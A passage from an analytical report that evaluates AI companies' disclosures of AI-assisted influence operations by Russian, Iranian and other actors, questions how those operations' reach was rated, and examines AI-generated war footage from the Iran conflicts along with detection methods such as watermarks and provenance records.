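Anthropic's Category Three ratings look too high. An operation that is on several platforms but does not spread belongs in Category Two, which is why Anthropic put the Malaysian platform there. Yet it put the Emirati campaign in Category Three for being active on several platforms. The Bangladeshi operation got the same rating, although Anthropic found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted its videos. In the Iranian state case, the operators had paid for campaigns on more than 100 channels, which does not count as organic spread.

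Some of this content may have broken out without being detected. Anthropic could not identify all the channels that published the Bangladeshi videos, and people outside the operation may have run some of them. But Nimmo observed that operations rarely stay in Category Three, because a story that spreads by itself on several platforms tends to attract reporters, so it would be odd for three of the eight rated operations to be in that category. Anthropic probably uses it for anything widely distributed, since the company describes the scale as measuring rising levels of "public exposure and distribution".

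The operator in the Emirati case used Claude to write testimony about Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic's summary of trends says the testimony was "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but its case study says Anthropic could not confirm whether the testimony reached its audience. If diplomats heard it, it may have mattered more than anything the 300 fake accounts posted.

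Anthropic was also inconsistent in scoring operators who own a broadcaster. Under Nimmo's rules, a broadcast on the operator's own station is not a breakout. Anthropic gave the Iranian exile network a two because it worked through its own outlets, the media of the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the political front of the MEK. These include television as well as satellite and shortwave radio. But Anthropic gave a four to the operation involving Radio Lengo Songo, a station that Wagner created.

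The radio operation may still deserve its rating if independent outlets picked up its stories. Anthropic says that local outlets carried them but doesn't say whether anyone paid the outlets to do so, and Politology had money for that purpose. OpenAI gave Sponsored Discontent a four even though its operators had probably paid for some of their articles, so payment may not lower a rating in practice. Airtime on the national broadcaster would be better evidence, because that station has its own audience.

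If owning a station is enough for Category Four, the exile network and the Russian state-media case should both be there too. Anthropic does not explain why it left the Russian case unrated. A rating was possible, since Nimmo thought the scale could cover even official government communications. But readers would have learned little from it, because a story that starts on a global television channel has a large audience before it spreads.

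The exile network's private conversations may have been more serious than its broadcasts. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live conversations with his contacts. They also analyzed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize AI was involved. People in Iran could be in danger if the authorities learned they had been talking to an opposition group. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes measuring private conversations like these, but the exile network's rating does not reflect them.

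Operators' own figures don't show how many real people an operation reached. The Malaysian dashboard counted the likes and views that fake accounts generated, including millions for one senior official. The operator once requested a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026), a news agency report on a Danish fact-checking site, says that Malaysia's government has since asked Anthropic for information about the operation. A policy response can put an operation in Category Six, but the government was responding to Anthropic's disclosure, so its request is not evidence that the operation had an audience.

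### State media as a route to an audience

Anthropic found the widest authentic reach where state media distributed the content, citing FM radio, satellite and shortwave radio, and global television. But only the exile network, which belongs to an opposition movement, used satellite and shortwave radio, so the pattern applies to established broadcasters in general, not just state media.

The Russian state-media case involved four Claude accounts. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used one to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and social media posts into Russian articles. The articles appeared on Telegram and on the website of the state news agency RIA Novosti. Other outlets repeated them so that the stories seemed independently confirmed. A contractor wrote Spanish articles for Sputnik's Latin American readers. An employee of a state-owned outlet produced captions, headlines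 and voiceover scripts for live television.

These outlets would have had an audience without Claude. If 100,000 people watch a news bulletin and Claude wrote one of its captions, AI-assisted content has reached 100,000 people, but AI has added no viewers. AI would add viewers if it let the outlet publish stories that its staff could not have produced, for example in another language. Anthropic says that Claude raised each person's output well beyond what they could manage alone, but it could not determine what share of the outlets' output involved Claude. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but regards their influence on public opinion as an open question.

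A ban slows the work of such an outlet's staff but does not reduce its audience. In Moldova, the former editor had used Claude to amplify fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before the parliamentary election of September 28, 2025. Anthropic's report covers accounts that the company stopped from December onward, so the ban came at least two months after the vote.

### How early disruption distorts the record

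A provider that stops operations early will report low engagement even if many of them were dangerous. Suppose 20 of 100 operations would break out if nobody intervened. A provider discloses 60 of the 100, including 45 it stopped before launch. It cannot tell in advance which ones will succeed, so one in five operations in each group would have broken out if left alone.

| Group | Operations | Breakouts if left alone | Actual breakouts |
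|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed, stopped before launch | 45 | 9 | 0 |
| Disclosed, after launch | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Never disclosed | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | **100** | **20** | **11** |

The true breakout rate is 20%, because three of the 15 operations that launched broke out. The public sees a rate of 5% because the 60 disclosed operations include 45 that never launched. At the 20% rate, the provider prevented nine breakouts by blocking those 45, assuming that the blocked operators did not move to another model.

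But the public would also see a 5% breakout rate if only one in 20 operations could ever break out and the provider stopped none of them before launch. That figure is therefore consistent with both very useful and nearly useless detection. To tell them apart, outsiders need to know how long each operation ran.

Anthropic's cases provide some of this information. Anthropic says it disrupted several operations before they could build an audience, but all nine had already published or broadcast something, so none resembles the 45 in the example. Some may have had too little time. The Malaysian operators registered their fake news site's domain on May 10, 2026, and Anthropic's period ends in August, so the site had less than four months. The Internet Research Agency took about two years to reach the top of the scale. Early disruption might explain the Malaysian result, but it explains the French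 sites less well and does not explain a radio station that had been operating since 2017.

### Choosing which cases to publish

Providers also choose which cases to describe, which creates a bias in the opposite direction. Anthropic says its cases are the "most notable and novel" activity it has found, not typical misuse. If the provider in the example had described only 12 of the 60 operations it caught, including all three breakouts, the public would see a breakout rate of 25%. That is slightly above the true rate of 20% and five times the 5% rate among all the operations it caught.

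If Anthropic mainly chose operations that had spread widely, the ones it left out probably reached even fewer people, which would strengthen the case that most AI-assisted influence operations fail. But Anthropic could also have chosen operations for their sponsor or technique. The list includes the Kenyan tweets, which had no visible audience, so reach was not the only criterion. Operations that Anthropic stopped before launch may be missing because there was little to report, and stopping them could be some of its most valuable work.

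A provider could reduce both biases by publishing a short entry for every influence operation it bans, giving the launch and ban dates, the rating and the evidence for that rating. The entries need not name anyone. Outsiders could then check whether operations that ran for a year spread further than those that ran for a month. That comparison could still mislead, because a successful operation is more likely to attract investigators and be banned sooner.

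## The fake institutes and journalists OpenAI exposed in 2026

Between August and October 2026, OpenAI exposed three operations that used invented institutes, news outlets or journalists to hide where their messages came from. OpenAI gave one of them, a Russian operation in Latin America, its first Category Five rating. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. AI therefore seems to have added little to the reach of the operation OpenAI rated highest, although the operation's use of AI helped OpenAI catch it.

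### The International Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel. Its website lists famous scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and publishes a "sovereignty index" that flatters Russia and disparages Western countries. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely Russian, that had been promoting the institute.

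OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that the site had copied 34 of them from elsewhere online. The site credited one, a Migration Policy Institute article, to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science. One of the real authors is Kate Hooper, so the operators may have confused the names. A speaker of a Slavic language seems to have drafted some of the other texts and put them through machine translation. One text about Germany's "traffic-light" coalition called it "the Svetofor coalition", after the word for a traffic light in Russian and several related languages.

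Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) found in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that the institute's list of experts included two scholars who had died before the institute existed. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a George Washington University professor whose work the site offered for download, told the reporter that she had no association with it.

According to OpenAI, its models did not write the articles or the institute's country reports. The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts that linked to the site, and told it to remove any linguistic hint that they were Russian. They also had it write replies to real people on Substack, usually asking them to follow the institute's channel. One operator generated German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which criticized Ukraine, the European Union and the German government. Another made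 logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of their activity.

Few people saw the typical post. The Telegram channels had larger audiences, with about 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Three. If all dozen channels were that size, together they had 120,000 to 240,000 followers, though some people probably followed several and some followers may have been fake. ChatGPT is known to have written posts for only one of these channels. For most of the others, it seems to have produced little that followers would have seen apart from a logo.

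The institute denies that it is a sham. Responding to coverage in the French newspaper *Le Monde*, it said that third parties' use of its publications did not prove "cooperation, coordination, funding, or a common underlying purpose". Anyone can indeed promote a think tank without its knowledge, and OpenAI says it can't determine how the Russian operators were connected to the institute, or to a few real people in Israel who may have represented it at conferences.

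But the institute's own Substack account posted replies that the ChatGPT users had generated, which an unconnected admirer could not have arranged without access to the account. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, also objects that the institute's unsigned statement did not address UNICEF's denial that it was the institute's partner.

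### The Social Research Center

OpenAI's second case was a more elaborate operation, which the company called Dark Clark after "Mia Clark", the invented head of a body called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk reports that the center presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes how the operators used the Clark persona to hire real researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. The researchers interviewed experts and wrote reports, and OpenAI thinks they did not know their employer was Russian.

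OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the center, many of them original research. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the company concluded the ChatGPT users controlled the center after finding that their reports discussed wage scales and hiring and firing decisions. OpenAI considers this the most complex front identity it has disrupted.

A center that publishes honest work on the Indian diaspora has no obvious benefit for Russia. One guess is that the operators wanted a respectable institution they could use later. The evidence of breakout comes from false stories they spread by other means. Most attacked Ukraine, while others interfered in local politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia.

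The operators may have belonged to Politology, the Russian organization behind the radio operation in the Central African Republic. They asked ChatGPT about Politology far more than about any other Russian organization. They also claimed credit for two of its earlier projects: a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs, and graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. But OpenAI found that the operators sometimes took credit for things they hadn't done, so it could not tell whether they were Politology's staff or a rival group trying to impress its bosses.

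### From a fake recording to an official denial

One of the false stories appeared in Bolivia in May 2026, during protests against the government. The operators released a fake recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and shut off the water to La Paz.

ChatGPT wrote scripts for some of the operation's recordings, though the published accounts do not establish that it wrote this one. This recording would not have required much writing. The rumor's timing made it dangerous, because people who were already protesting could easily believe that the government would cut off their water. Part of the operation's fake material circulated online, and this recording prompted the Bolivian government to issue a public denial.

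Johnson interprets such denials as a sign that a story has become too big for the authorities to ignore. But a government facing protests has good reason to deny a rumor about the water supply while it is still small. The denial shows that officials had heard about the recording, but not how many residents had. It may even have spread the rumor to people who had missed it.

The operators spread a TikTok video falsely claiming that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit Ecuadorians to fight for Ukraine, along with fake recordings of Ukraine's consul insulting Ecuadorians. The fact-checking outlet Lupa Media reported on the video in March. A fact-check is better evidence of spread than the operators' own reports because it comes from outside the operation. But fact-checkers also choose stories for the harm they could do, so a fact-check doesn't show how many people saw a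 story.

### Does Dark Clark deserve a five?

A different fake led to the Category Five rating, and NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) traces it from Peru to Poland. The operators said they had posed as the regional education authority and emailed schools in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a movement for Ukrainian independence before and during the Second World War. Ukrainian nationalists admire him, but he is hated in Poland because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

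The operators said some schools obeyed and sent back photographs. Nobody outside the operation has confirmed how many did, but the Peruvian outlet *Extra* reported that one school had held such an event. A Polish news report about it followed in July, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning the entry of people who professed support for Bandera.

Under Nimmo's 2020 definition, an operation reaches Category Five when a celebrity or politician amplifies its message, so one lawmaker is enough. The school event did happen, but the operation still qualifies because it deceived people about who was behind it. The Bolivian government's denial would not have qualified, because the government was trying to stop the rumor.

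The operation could arguably even be rated Category Six, which includes concrete action, because a school held an event in response to a forged email. But the operators staged that event to create a news story, much as Storm-1516 hires actors for its videos. The case for Category Six would be stronger if someone had acted on the story after it was published, and the Polish lawmaker only made a suggestion.

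The Category Five rating is therefore reasonable under the rules, but it is a very weak indicator of how many people the operation reached. Nimmo's example of Category Five was Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, whose audience was vastly larger than that of a single member of the European Parliament. The lawmaker may also have needed little persuading, since OpenAI says the fake drew on existing tensions between Poles and Ukrainians and added to them.

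Johnson describes the October cases as the first high-impact campaigns that OpenAI has reported. Dark Clark was the first operation that OpenAI rated a five, but the Iranian operation received a four, a rating OpenAI had already given to Sponsored Discontent, Trolling Stone and No Bell. Many other earlier operations had received lower ratings. Sponsored Discontent, Trolling Stone and No Bell had also placed articles on news sites.

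### Seven journalists who did not exist

OpenAI called the Iranian operation Bogus Bylines. Its operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles in their names to small and medium-sized outlets that cover international affairs. Most of the articles were about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 that about a dozen outlets published between July 2025 and October 2026. That is six or seven a month, fewer than the Russian site DCWeekly averaged in a day.

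The total includes articles that one outlet republished from another and some that no editor had approved. One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before they appear. The operators had clearer success with Middle East Monitor, a British site that published at least 21 articles under four of the false names, according to NBC News reporting cited by NPR.

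The size of the audience is uncertain here too. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but few followers see any given post, and fewer open the link. If 2% saw a post and 2% of those opened the link, the article would gain about 800 readers. Johnson reports that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. Those counts may understate readership, but there is no sign that any article was widely read.

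The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few views, likes or replies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the articles a four and the comments a two. The same group used OpenAI's models for both, so AI alone cannot explain the difference. The articles probably scored higher because they appeared in outlets that already had readers.

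According to OpenAI, among the 30 influence operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that placed content in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This pattern is probably real, since Bogus Bylines, Dark Clark and the earlier operations rated four all fit it. But the ratings exaggerate it, because any operation that gets an article published in a mainstream outlet is rated four, however few people read the article.

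### How much reach AI added

The operations differed in how much of the material that reached the public involved ChatGPT.

| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | Other known uses | Where its widest known audience came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Burke Institute | Promotional posts and replies | German Telegram posts, logos, summaries of channel activity | Telegram channels |
| Dark Clark | Internal reports | Translation and editing, forged leaked documents, scripts for recordings | News outlets in Peru and Poland, a politician's response |
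| Bogus Bylines | Improving articles and writing pitches to editors | Social media comments, internal reports | News and opinion sites |

An internal report adds nothing to an operation's reach, because the public never sees it. At most it frees some staff time for other work. Most of the activity OpenAI saw from Dark Clark did not involve creating campaign material. The fake Peruvian email mainly required knowing that schools would obey the education authority, and the operators could have sent it without ChatGPT.

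ChatGPT may have been more useful for the forgeries. The operators worked in Russian and needed convincing Spanish, but they could hardly ask their researchers in Latin America to translate a forged document without revealing what kind of organization employed them. A model could do the translation cheaply, but so could a Spanish translator in Moscow. The advantage was therefore probably small for an operation that could afford to pay salaries on another continent.

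AI probably made the most difference to the Iranian operation. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut there because it helped the operators write English that legitimate outlets would publish. He thinks a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more to do that a few years ago. OpenAI is more cautious, saying that both October cases closely resembled complex operations from before the AI age, with AI making some of the work easier.

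The two views are compatible. If weaker English would have halved the operators' placements, AI added about 50 articles. If they would otherwise have hired a good translator, AI added none and only saved them the fee. Iranian operators did not need AI to reach Category Four, since Endless Mayfly got a false story into Reuters without it. But Endless Mayfly needed only one false story to be published, while Bogus Bylines had to satisfy editors month after month, and fluent English matters more for that.

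### Catching operations through their paperwork

In its August report, OpenAI argues that AI companies have good reason to look for such operations even though AI played a limited role in these cases. Operators who use AI only for supporting work can still expose the rest of what they do, so a provider may learn a great deal from catching them even if its model added almost no reach.

Dark Clark is the clearest example of this intelligence argument. An operator asks ChatGPT to turn notes into a report for a superior. To be useful, the report has to include what the group did, where, and with what results. Investigators can then check whether the events it describes, such as a school event in Lima, took place. If they did, investigators can connect public events that had seemed unrelated and tell other companies, governments or reporters.

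OpenAI had already benefited from this kind of paperwork in 2025. The operators of Sneer Review, the probably Chinese network with the suspicious TikTok comments, used OpenAI's models to write a performance review describing how they had set up and run the operation. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that the network's behavior on social media closely matched the procedures in the review.

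Such documents are not reliable on their own. Staff have an incentive to exaggerate, and OpenAI warned that Dark Clark's claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". A provider that published the operators' reports without checking them would be advertising their work. The documents are useful as leads, especially when they describe something that outsiders can check.

### What OpenAI added to public knowledge

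The intelligence argument justifies detection only if a provider learns something that others did not know and someone can use it. The Burke case best meets the first condition. OpenAI believes that nobody had reported the operation before, although much of the evidence was public, since anyone could have searched for the copied articles or asked the listed experts whether they had joined. The posts written with ChatGPT gave OpenAI a reason to look, as well as evidence of a Russian origin, which the website hid.

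Lupa Media and the Bolivian government had already rejected individual Dark Clark stories, and journalists had exposed Politology in greater depth than OpenAI did. In February 2026, Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, published an investigation based on leaked documents. According to Lautman, it identified more than 60 Russian operatives and named intelligence officers who helped run the organization in Africa and Latin America. In July, All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology paid for ChatGPT and Claude, but did not establish whether those accounts were connected to Dark Clark.

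OpenAI connected the fakes to a single Russian group and revealed that the group had a research center. It also corrected the Peruvian story. Readers in Peru and Poland could have believed that a school had decided to honor Bandera, or that the education authority had told it to, but they now had evidence that Russian operators had sent the instruction. OpenAI did not attribute the operation to any Russian agency. On that question, the public has learned far more about Politology from leaked documents than about Dark Clark from ChatGPT records.

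In the Iranian case, OpenAI linked seven apparently independent writers to one operation. The activity looked like the work of an influence-for-hire firm, but OpenAI could not identify the firm or its client. The first known article appeared 15 months before OpenAI's report and the last appeared in the same month as the report, so the operators had plenty of time to place their work before OpenAI exposed them. The Polish lawmaker had also reacted to the Peruvian story months before OpenAI exposed it. In these two cases, the benefit of detection must therefore come mainly from what it prevented later.

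### What happened after the bans

After reviewing information from OpenAI, Meta disrupted related activity by the Burke operation on Facebook and Instagram. Meta also found that the operators had tried to place invented papers by fictitious authors on real academic research sites. OpenAI's report does not describe these papers, so sharing this information revealed more of the operation than OpenAI had found alone.

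The institute's website was still publishing in early September, however. OpenAI's investigation had helped it correct the byline on the migration article, which Quiroz-Gutierrez reports was changed from Kate Howell to Kate Hooper.

Middle East Monitor took down the invented journalists' author pages. At Daily Kos, the persona's posts were still online when NPR reported on them, although the community rules forbid pretending to be someone else. OpenAI says it gave information on both October cases to the relevant authorities, but this does not show what they did with it. The center's researchers can at least now find out who was employing them, which should make it harder for the operators to keep using them.

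Brandt considers the Burke operation's reach modest and its infrastructure more significant. Brandt thinks AI is speeding up foreign influence operations but not completely transforming them. With AI, the operators could promote the institute in several languages without the mistakes that used to give such campaigns away. ChatGPT made the profile picture for one of the Telegram channels, but the channel's description, apparently written without ChatGPT, still contained such mistakes, promising "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

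OpenAI found that the operation used ChatGPT to promote an institute built mostly from copied work. The Council on Foreign Relations page overstates this by introducing Brandt's article with the claim that the operation used ChatGPT to build the institute. Brandt's main conclusion doesn't depend on that claim. Brandt argues that AI companies can see activity that social media platforms and governments may miss, and should publish regular reports on it, as social media companies already do. The reports would give researchers leads and allow other companies to act.

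Meta's response is good evidence for the last part of that argument, but the evidence that exposure reduced anyone's audience is much weaker. Nobody has compared the Burke channels' followers before and after the report, for instance, or checked whether the Iranian operators have returned under new names. Exposure probably did more damage to Dark Clark than to Bogus Bylines, because a new byline is very easy to create, while a research center with salaried staff and 60 articles is harder to replace.

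The intelligence argument also depends on operators continuing to be careless. OpenAI publicized the Sneer Review performance review in June 2025, and Dark Clark's operators were still writing their reports with ChatGPT in 2026, so publicity does not deter every operator. Linvill compared them to ordinary office workers looking for a shortcut. But internal reports, which reveal the most about an operation, are also some of the easiest work to move out of a provider's sight. They don't need the polished English that an editor expects, and an open-weight model on a private computer can write them well enough.

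## AI-generated war footage from the Iran conflicts of 2025 and 2026

Fake footage of the wars with Iran seems to contradict the evidence that AI-assisted influence operations reach small audiences. Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and the two countries fought for twelve days. The United States and Israel began a second war on February 28, 2026. During both wars, fake scenes of burning cities and warships drew far larger audiences than the Bogus Bylines articles or the posts that Iranian state institutions wrote with Claude.

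The BBC's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation* reports that in June 2025 the three most-viewed fake videos had over 100 million views between them, and one AI-generated image of missiles falling on Tel Aviv had 27 million. In the first week or so of the second war, the AI fakes that BBC fact-checkers examined had hundreds of millions of views, according to their article, which the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline republished. The Decoder's *AI generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that *The New York Times* found more than 110 different fakes in two weeks.

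### What the view counts include

Journalists get such totals by adding up the view counts on individual posts, often across several platforms. X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, even if the user doesn't watch the video, and it can count the same person more than once.

The largest total comes from *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. ISD used software that collects engagement figures to follow two networks on X, which it named BRICS4CLICKS and Verified4War. Their 41 accounts got about 1.14 billion views in four weeks. That would be about 114 million people if the average viewer saw ten of their posts, or about 23 million if the average was 50. ISD thinks the networks probably inflated some of their own figures.

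Much of this content did not involve AI. ISD counted all the networks' posts, and the most popular one from BRICS4CLICKS, with over 16 million views, listed the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. The BBC calls its three leading videos "fake" but does not say that AI made all of them. A TikTok clip with 21.1 million views that supposedly showed Iran shooting down an Israeli F-35 came from a flight simulator. Some old footage of other attacks also got over 20 million views, so fakes could get many views without AI.

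### How individual fakes spread

An early success in June 2025 was an AI-generated video showing Tel Aviv in ruins from above. *The First AI War*, by the Canada-based Iranian fact-checking organization Factnameh, traces it to an Arabic TikTok account that regularly posts AI-generated "fantasy destruction". The *Tehran Times*, a newspaper affiliated with the Iranian state, posted the video on X as breaking news with the words "Doomsday in Tel Aviv". Factnameh debunked it and X users attached a correction, but the newspaper left it online. Three other Iranian outlets then published a "before and after" compilation made almost entirely of AI footage.

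*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a clip of a huge explosion first appeared on a YouTube channel that specializes in synthetic explosions. People later reposted it on TikTok and elsewhere as real footage from Iran. In both cases the deception began when somebody changed the caption, so the company whose model made the explosion clip would have seen only a customer generating videos of explosions.

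*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that the researchers call PRISONBREAK. On June 23, 2025, Israeli aircraft bombed Evin Prison in Tehran between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m. At 12:05, one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video of a strike on the prison entrance. The first real video that the researchers found on X appeared a minute later. Several international news outlets republished the fake video before BBC Persian identified it as fabricated.

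Half an hour after the video appeared, the network began urging people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates. Most of these posts got very few views, though one with a second, professionally edited video got 46,000. The researchers say the network failed to bring a crowd to the prison. They think an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran the network, mainly because the accounts seemed to know about the attack in advance.

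Publication by the news outlets would put this operation in Category Four of the Breakout Scale. Israel's foreign minister also shared a video of the attack, apparently the one the outlets published, which forensic analysts later judged to be probably AI-generated. A politician's post normally puts an operation in Category Five, but this post hardly counts as a breakout if the minister's own government ran the operation.

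In the second war, the *Tehran Times* shared a satellite image appearing to show heavy damage at the US Navy's Fifth Fleet headquarters in Bahrain. Iran had hit the base the day before, but Google's detector showed that a Google AI tool had generated or edited the image. BBC Verify found that it was apparently based on a real satellite image from February 2025, since three parked vehicles were in exactly the same places in both.

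Debunking does not necessarily stop a fake from circulating. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (2026) is a September 8 fact-check of a video that had been online since at least March but that someone had given a new date.

### Who posted the fakes

Many of the accounts seem to have been run for money. X pays eligible users whose posts attract a lot of engagement. In March 2026 its head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company had found a man in Pakistan posting AI war videos from 31 hacked accounts, renamed "Iran War Monitor" or similar. According to IANS's *X exposes Pakistani operator running 31 accounts to share AI-generated Iran war*, X also found accounts run from Pakistan that posed as Israeli women soldiers under names such as "IDF Girl". Bier said that 99% of cases were attempts to profit from the payments. X has published no data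 to support that figure, and it has an interest in blaming petty fraud rather than foreign propaganda.

The pay is modest. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher in Australia, told BBC Verify that X might pay $8 to $12 per million views by verified users. Even if all 1.14 billion views of ISD's two networks had come from verified users, the networks would have earned about $9,000 to $14,000 for the month, or at most about $330 per account. That could still be worthwhile in a poor country, especially for someone who runs dozens of accounts.

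Official Iranian accounts openly sought attention for the state. Sikora and Bodnar's *Iran's diplomats launch a meme war* (2026) tracked about 150 accounts belonging to embassies and officials. These accounts got 896 million views in the first 50 days of the war, up from 55 million in the 50 days before. Most of their AI content was obviously artificial. The most popular post, which shows Jesus slapping Donald Trump into a pit of fire, got 24.1 million views. ASL19's *Inside the Influence Network of Iran's Diplomatic Missions on X* (2026) gives a lower total of nearly 600 million views by May 10, probably because it covers only 98 embassies and consulates and leaves out popular officials such as the foreign minister.

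Covert state operations are harder to identify within the total view counts. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) attributes one operation to Iran, in which the security company Cyabra found 47 fake accounts posting AI videos of American military funerals, distressed soldiers and grieving families. The videos got over 40 million views, and hundreds of them probably came from only two or three prompts. Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* describes a larger campaign of AI fakes that got over 145 million views on X, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in under two weeks. Cyabra judged 19% of the accounts it analyzed to be fake, so many of the others may have belonged to ordinary users.

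Explosive Media, which makes AI-generated videos in the style of Lego films, falls somewhere between open and covert propaganda. It presents itself as independent and student-run, but a representative admitted to the BBC that the Iranian government is a customer. If the government commissioned videos that viewers took for students' work, those videos meet the definition of an influence operation. The connection became much less secret after the BBC reported it.

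### How much of the reach counts

| Who posted | What the count covers | Views | Influence operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISONBREAK | Most-viewed call to free the prisoners | 46,000 | Yes, probably Israeli |
| 47 fake accounts | AI videos of American losses | Over 40 million | Yes, if Recorded Future's attribution is right |
| Cyabra's larger campaign | Activity on four platforms in under two weeks | Over 145 million | Yes according to Cyabra, but only 19% of the accounts it analyzed were fake |
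| BRICS4CLICKS and Verified4War | All posts in four weeks, with or without AI | 1.14 billion | Unclear, because the motive is unknown |
| Iranian embassies and officials | All posts in 50 days, with or without AI | 896 million | No, they used their own names |

What the embassies did doesn't count as an influence operation because they hid nothing. Posting videos of fake explosions only for money doesn't count either, even under a false name and even if the videos happen to change people's minds.

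ISD's two networks are hard to classify as influence operations, and the answer depends largely on them. Iranian embassies, a Russian diplomat and accounts associated with the Russian operation Storm-1516 shared posts from BRICS4CLICKS. But ISD found no other sign of state backing and could not tell whether the operators wanted money or had political aims. The accounts bought X's paid verification, and Verified4War asked followers questions such as whether they stood with Iran, a common way to attract replies, which suggests a commercial motive. However, both networks consistently took Iran's side, while a purely commercial operator could have catered to both sides.

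Apart from PRISONBREAK's small audience, the remaining figures are Cyabra's 40 million and 145 million views, which may overlap. The 40 million figure is easier to interpret because all 47 accounts were fake and it counts only views of AI-generated content. Even their sum is less than a tenth of the roughly 2 billion views that ISD's networks and the Iranian officials received, but either figure is far higher than most of OpenAI's cases achieved. AI also seems to have made the funeral videos' reach possible, since hiring actors to stage hundreds of military funerals would have been slow and expensive. However, Cyabra sells tools to detect fake accounts, and its totals do not show how many views came from real people.

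### Recorded Future's assessment

Recorded Future concluded in July 2026 that AI had "almost certainly" improved Iran's cyber and influence operations without fundamentally changing its doctrine. Iran was already using cheap, deniable methods, including drones, hacking and propaganda, to offset its enemies' military superiority before it had AI. Recorded Future thinks Iran has benefited most from using AI for propaganda. Explosive Media says it can produce a two-minute video in about 24 hours.

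The firm sells threat intelligence and so has a commercial reason to emphasize growing threats, which makes its finding that AI did not transform Iran's approach more credible. Its claim that AI expanded the reach of Iran's campaigns has weaker support. Iran's official accounts posted almost four times as often after the war began, and each post got about four times as many views. Sikora and Bodnar argue that the war alone cannot explain this and credit the accounts' new use of humor. But many of the successful jokes were plain text. When Trump demanded that Iran open the Strait of Hormuz, Iran's embassy in Zimbabwe replied that it had lost the keys, and the reply got 6.9 million views.

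Recorded Future also found that STORM-2035, the Iranian network whose tweets about Scottish independence OpenAI had rated Category One, survived a Meta takedown in early 2026. Within a day of the first strikes, the network switched to supporting the Iranian government, and it posted an AI image of a destroyed American base. Recorded Future gives no audience figures, so the network may still have had very few readers, but its survival shows that a failed operation can keep accounts ready for a crisis.

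### Detection for video and image generators

A video generator can refuse requests, as ChatGPT did in the Takaichi case. Refusals work poorly for war footage because a filmmaker may legitimately ask for a video of a missile hitting a city. The operators of the 47 accounts would have been easier to catch, since generating hundreds of videos of weeping military families from nearly identical prompts is suspicious. This assumes they used a single company's generator and a small number of customer accounts.

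**Visible labels** tell viewers that AI made the content. A generator can print a logo on the picture, or the platform can add a notice. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, warns that people can easily crop such marks out. Platforms often depend on uploaders to disclose the use of AI, which deceptive uploaders won't do.

**Hidden watermarks** are patterns in an image or video that software can detect but people can't see. Google's is called SynthID. Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict* reports that fact-checkers found it in a viral picture of Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper on fire and in another of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, dead under rubble. A hidden watermark is good evidence of AI use, but an image or video without one may still be AI-generated, since other generators may not add one.

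A **provenance record** is a history stored with a file that can show what tool created the file and how people edited it. The main standard comes from an industry coalition called C2PA. Some generators don't attach a record, and users can easily remove one before posting.

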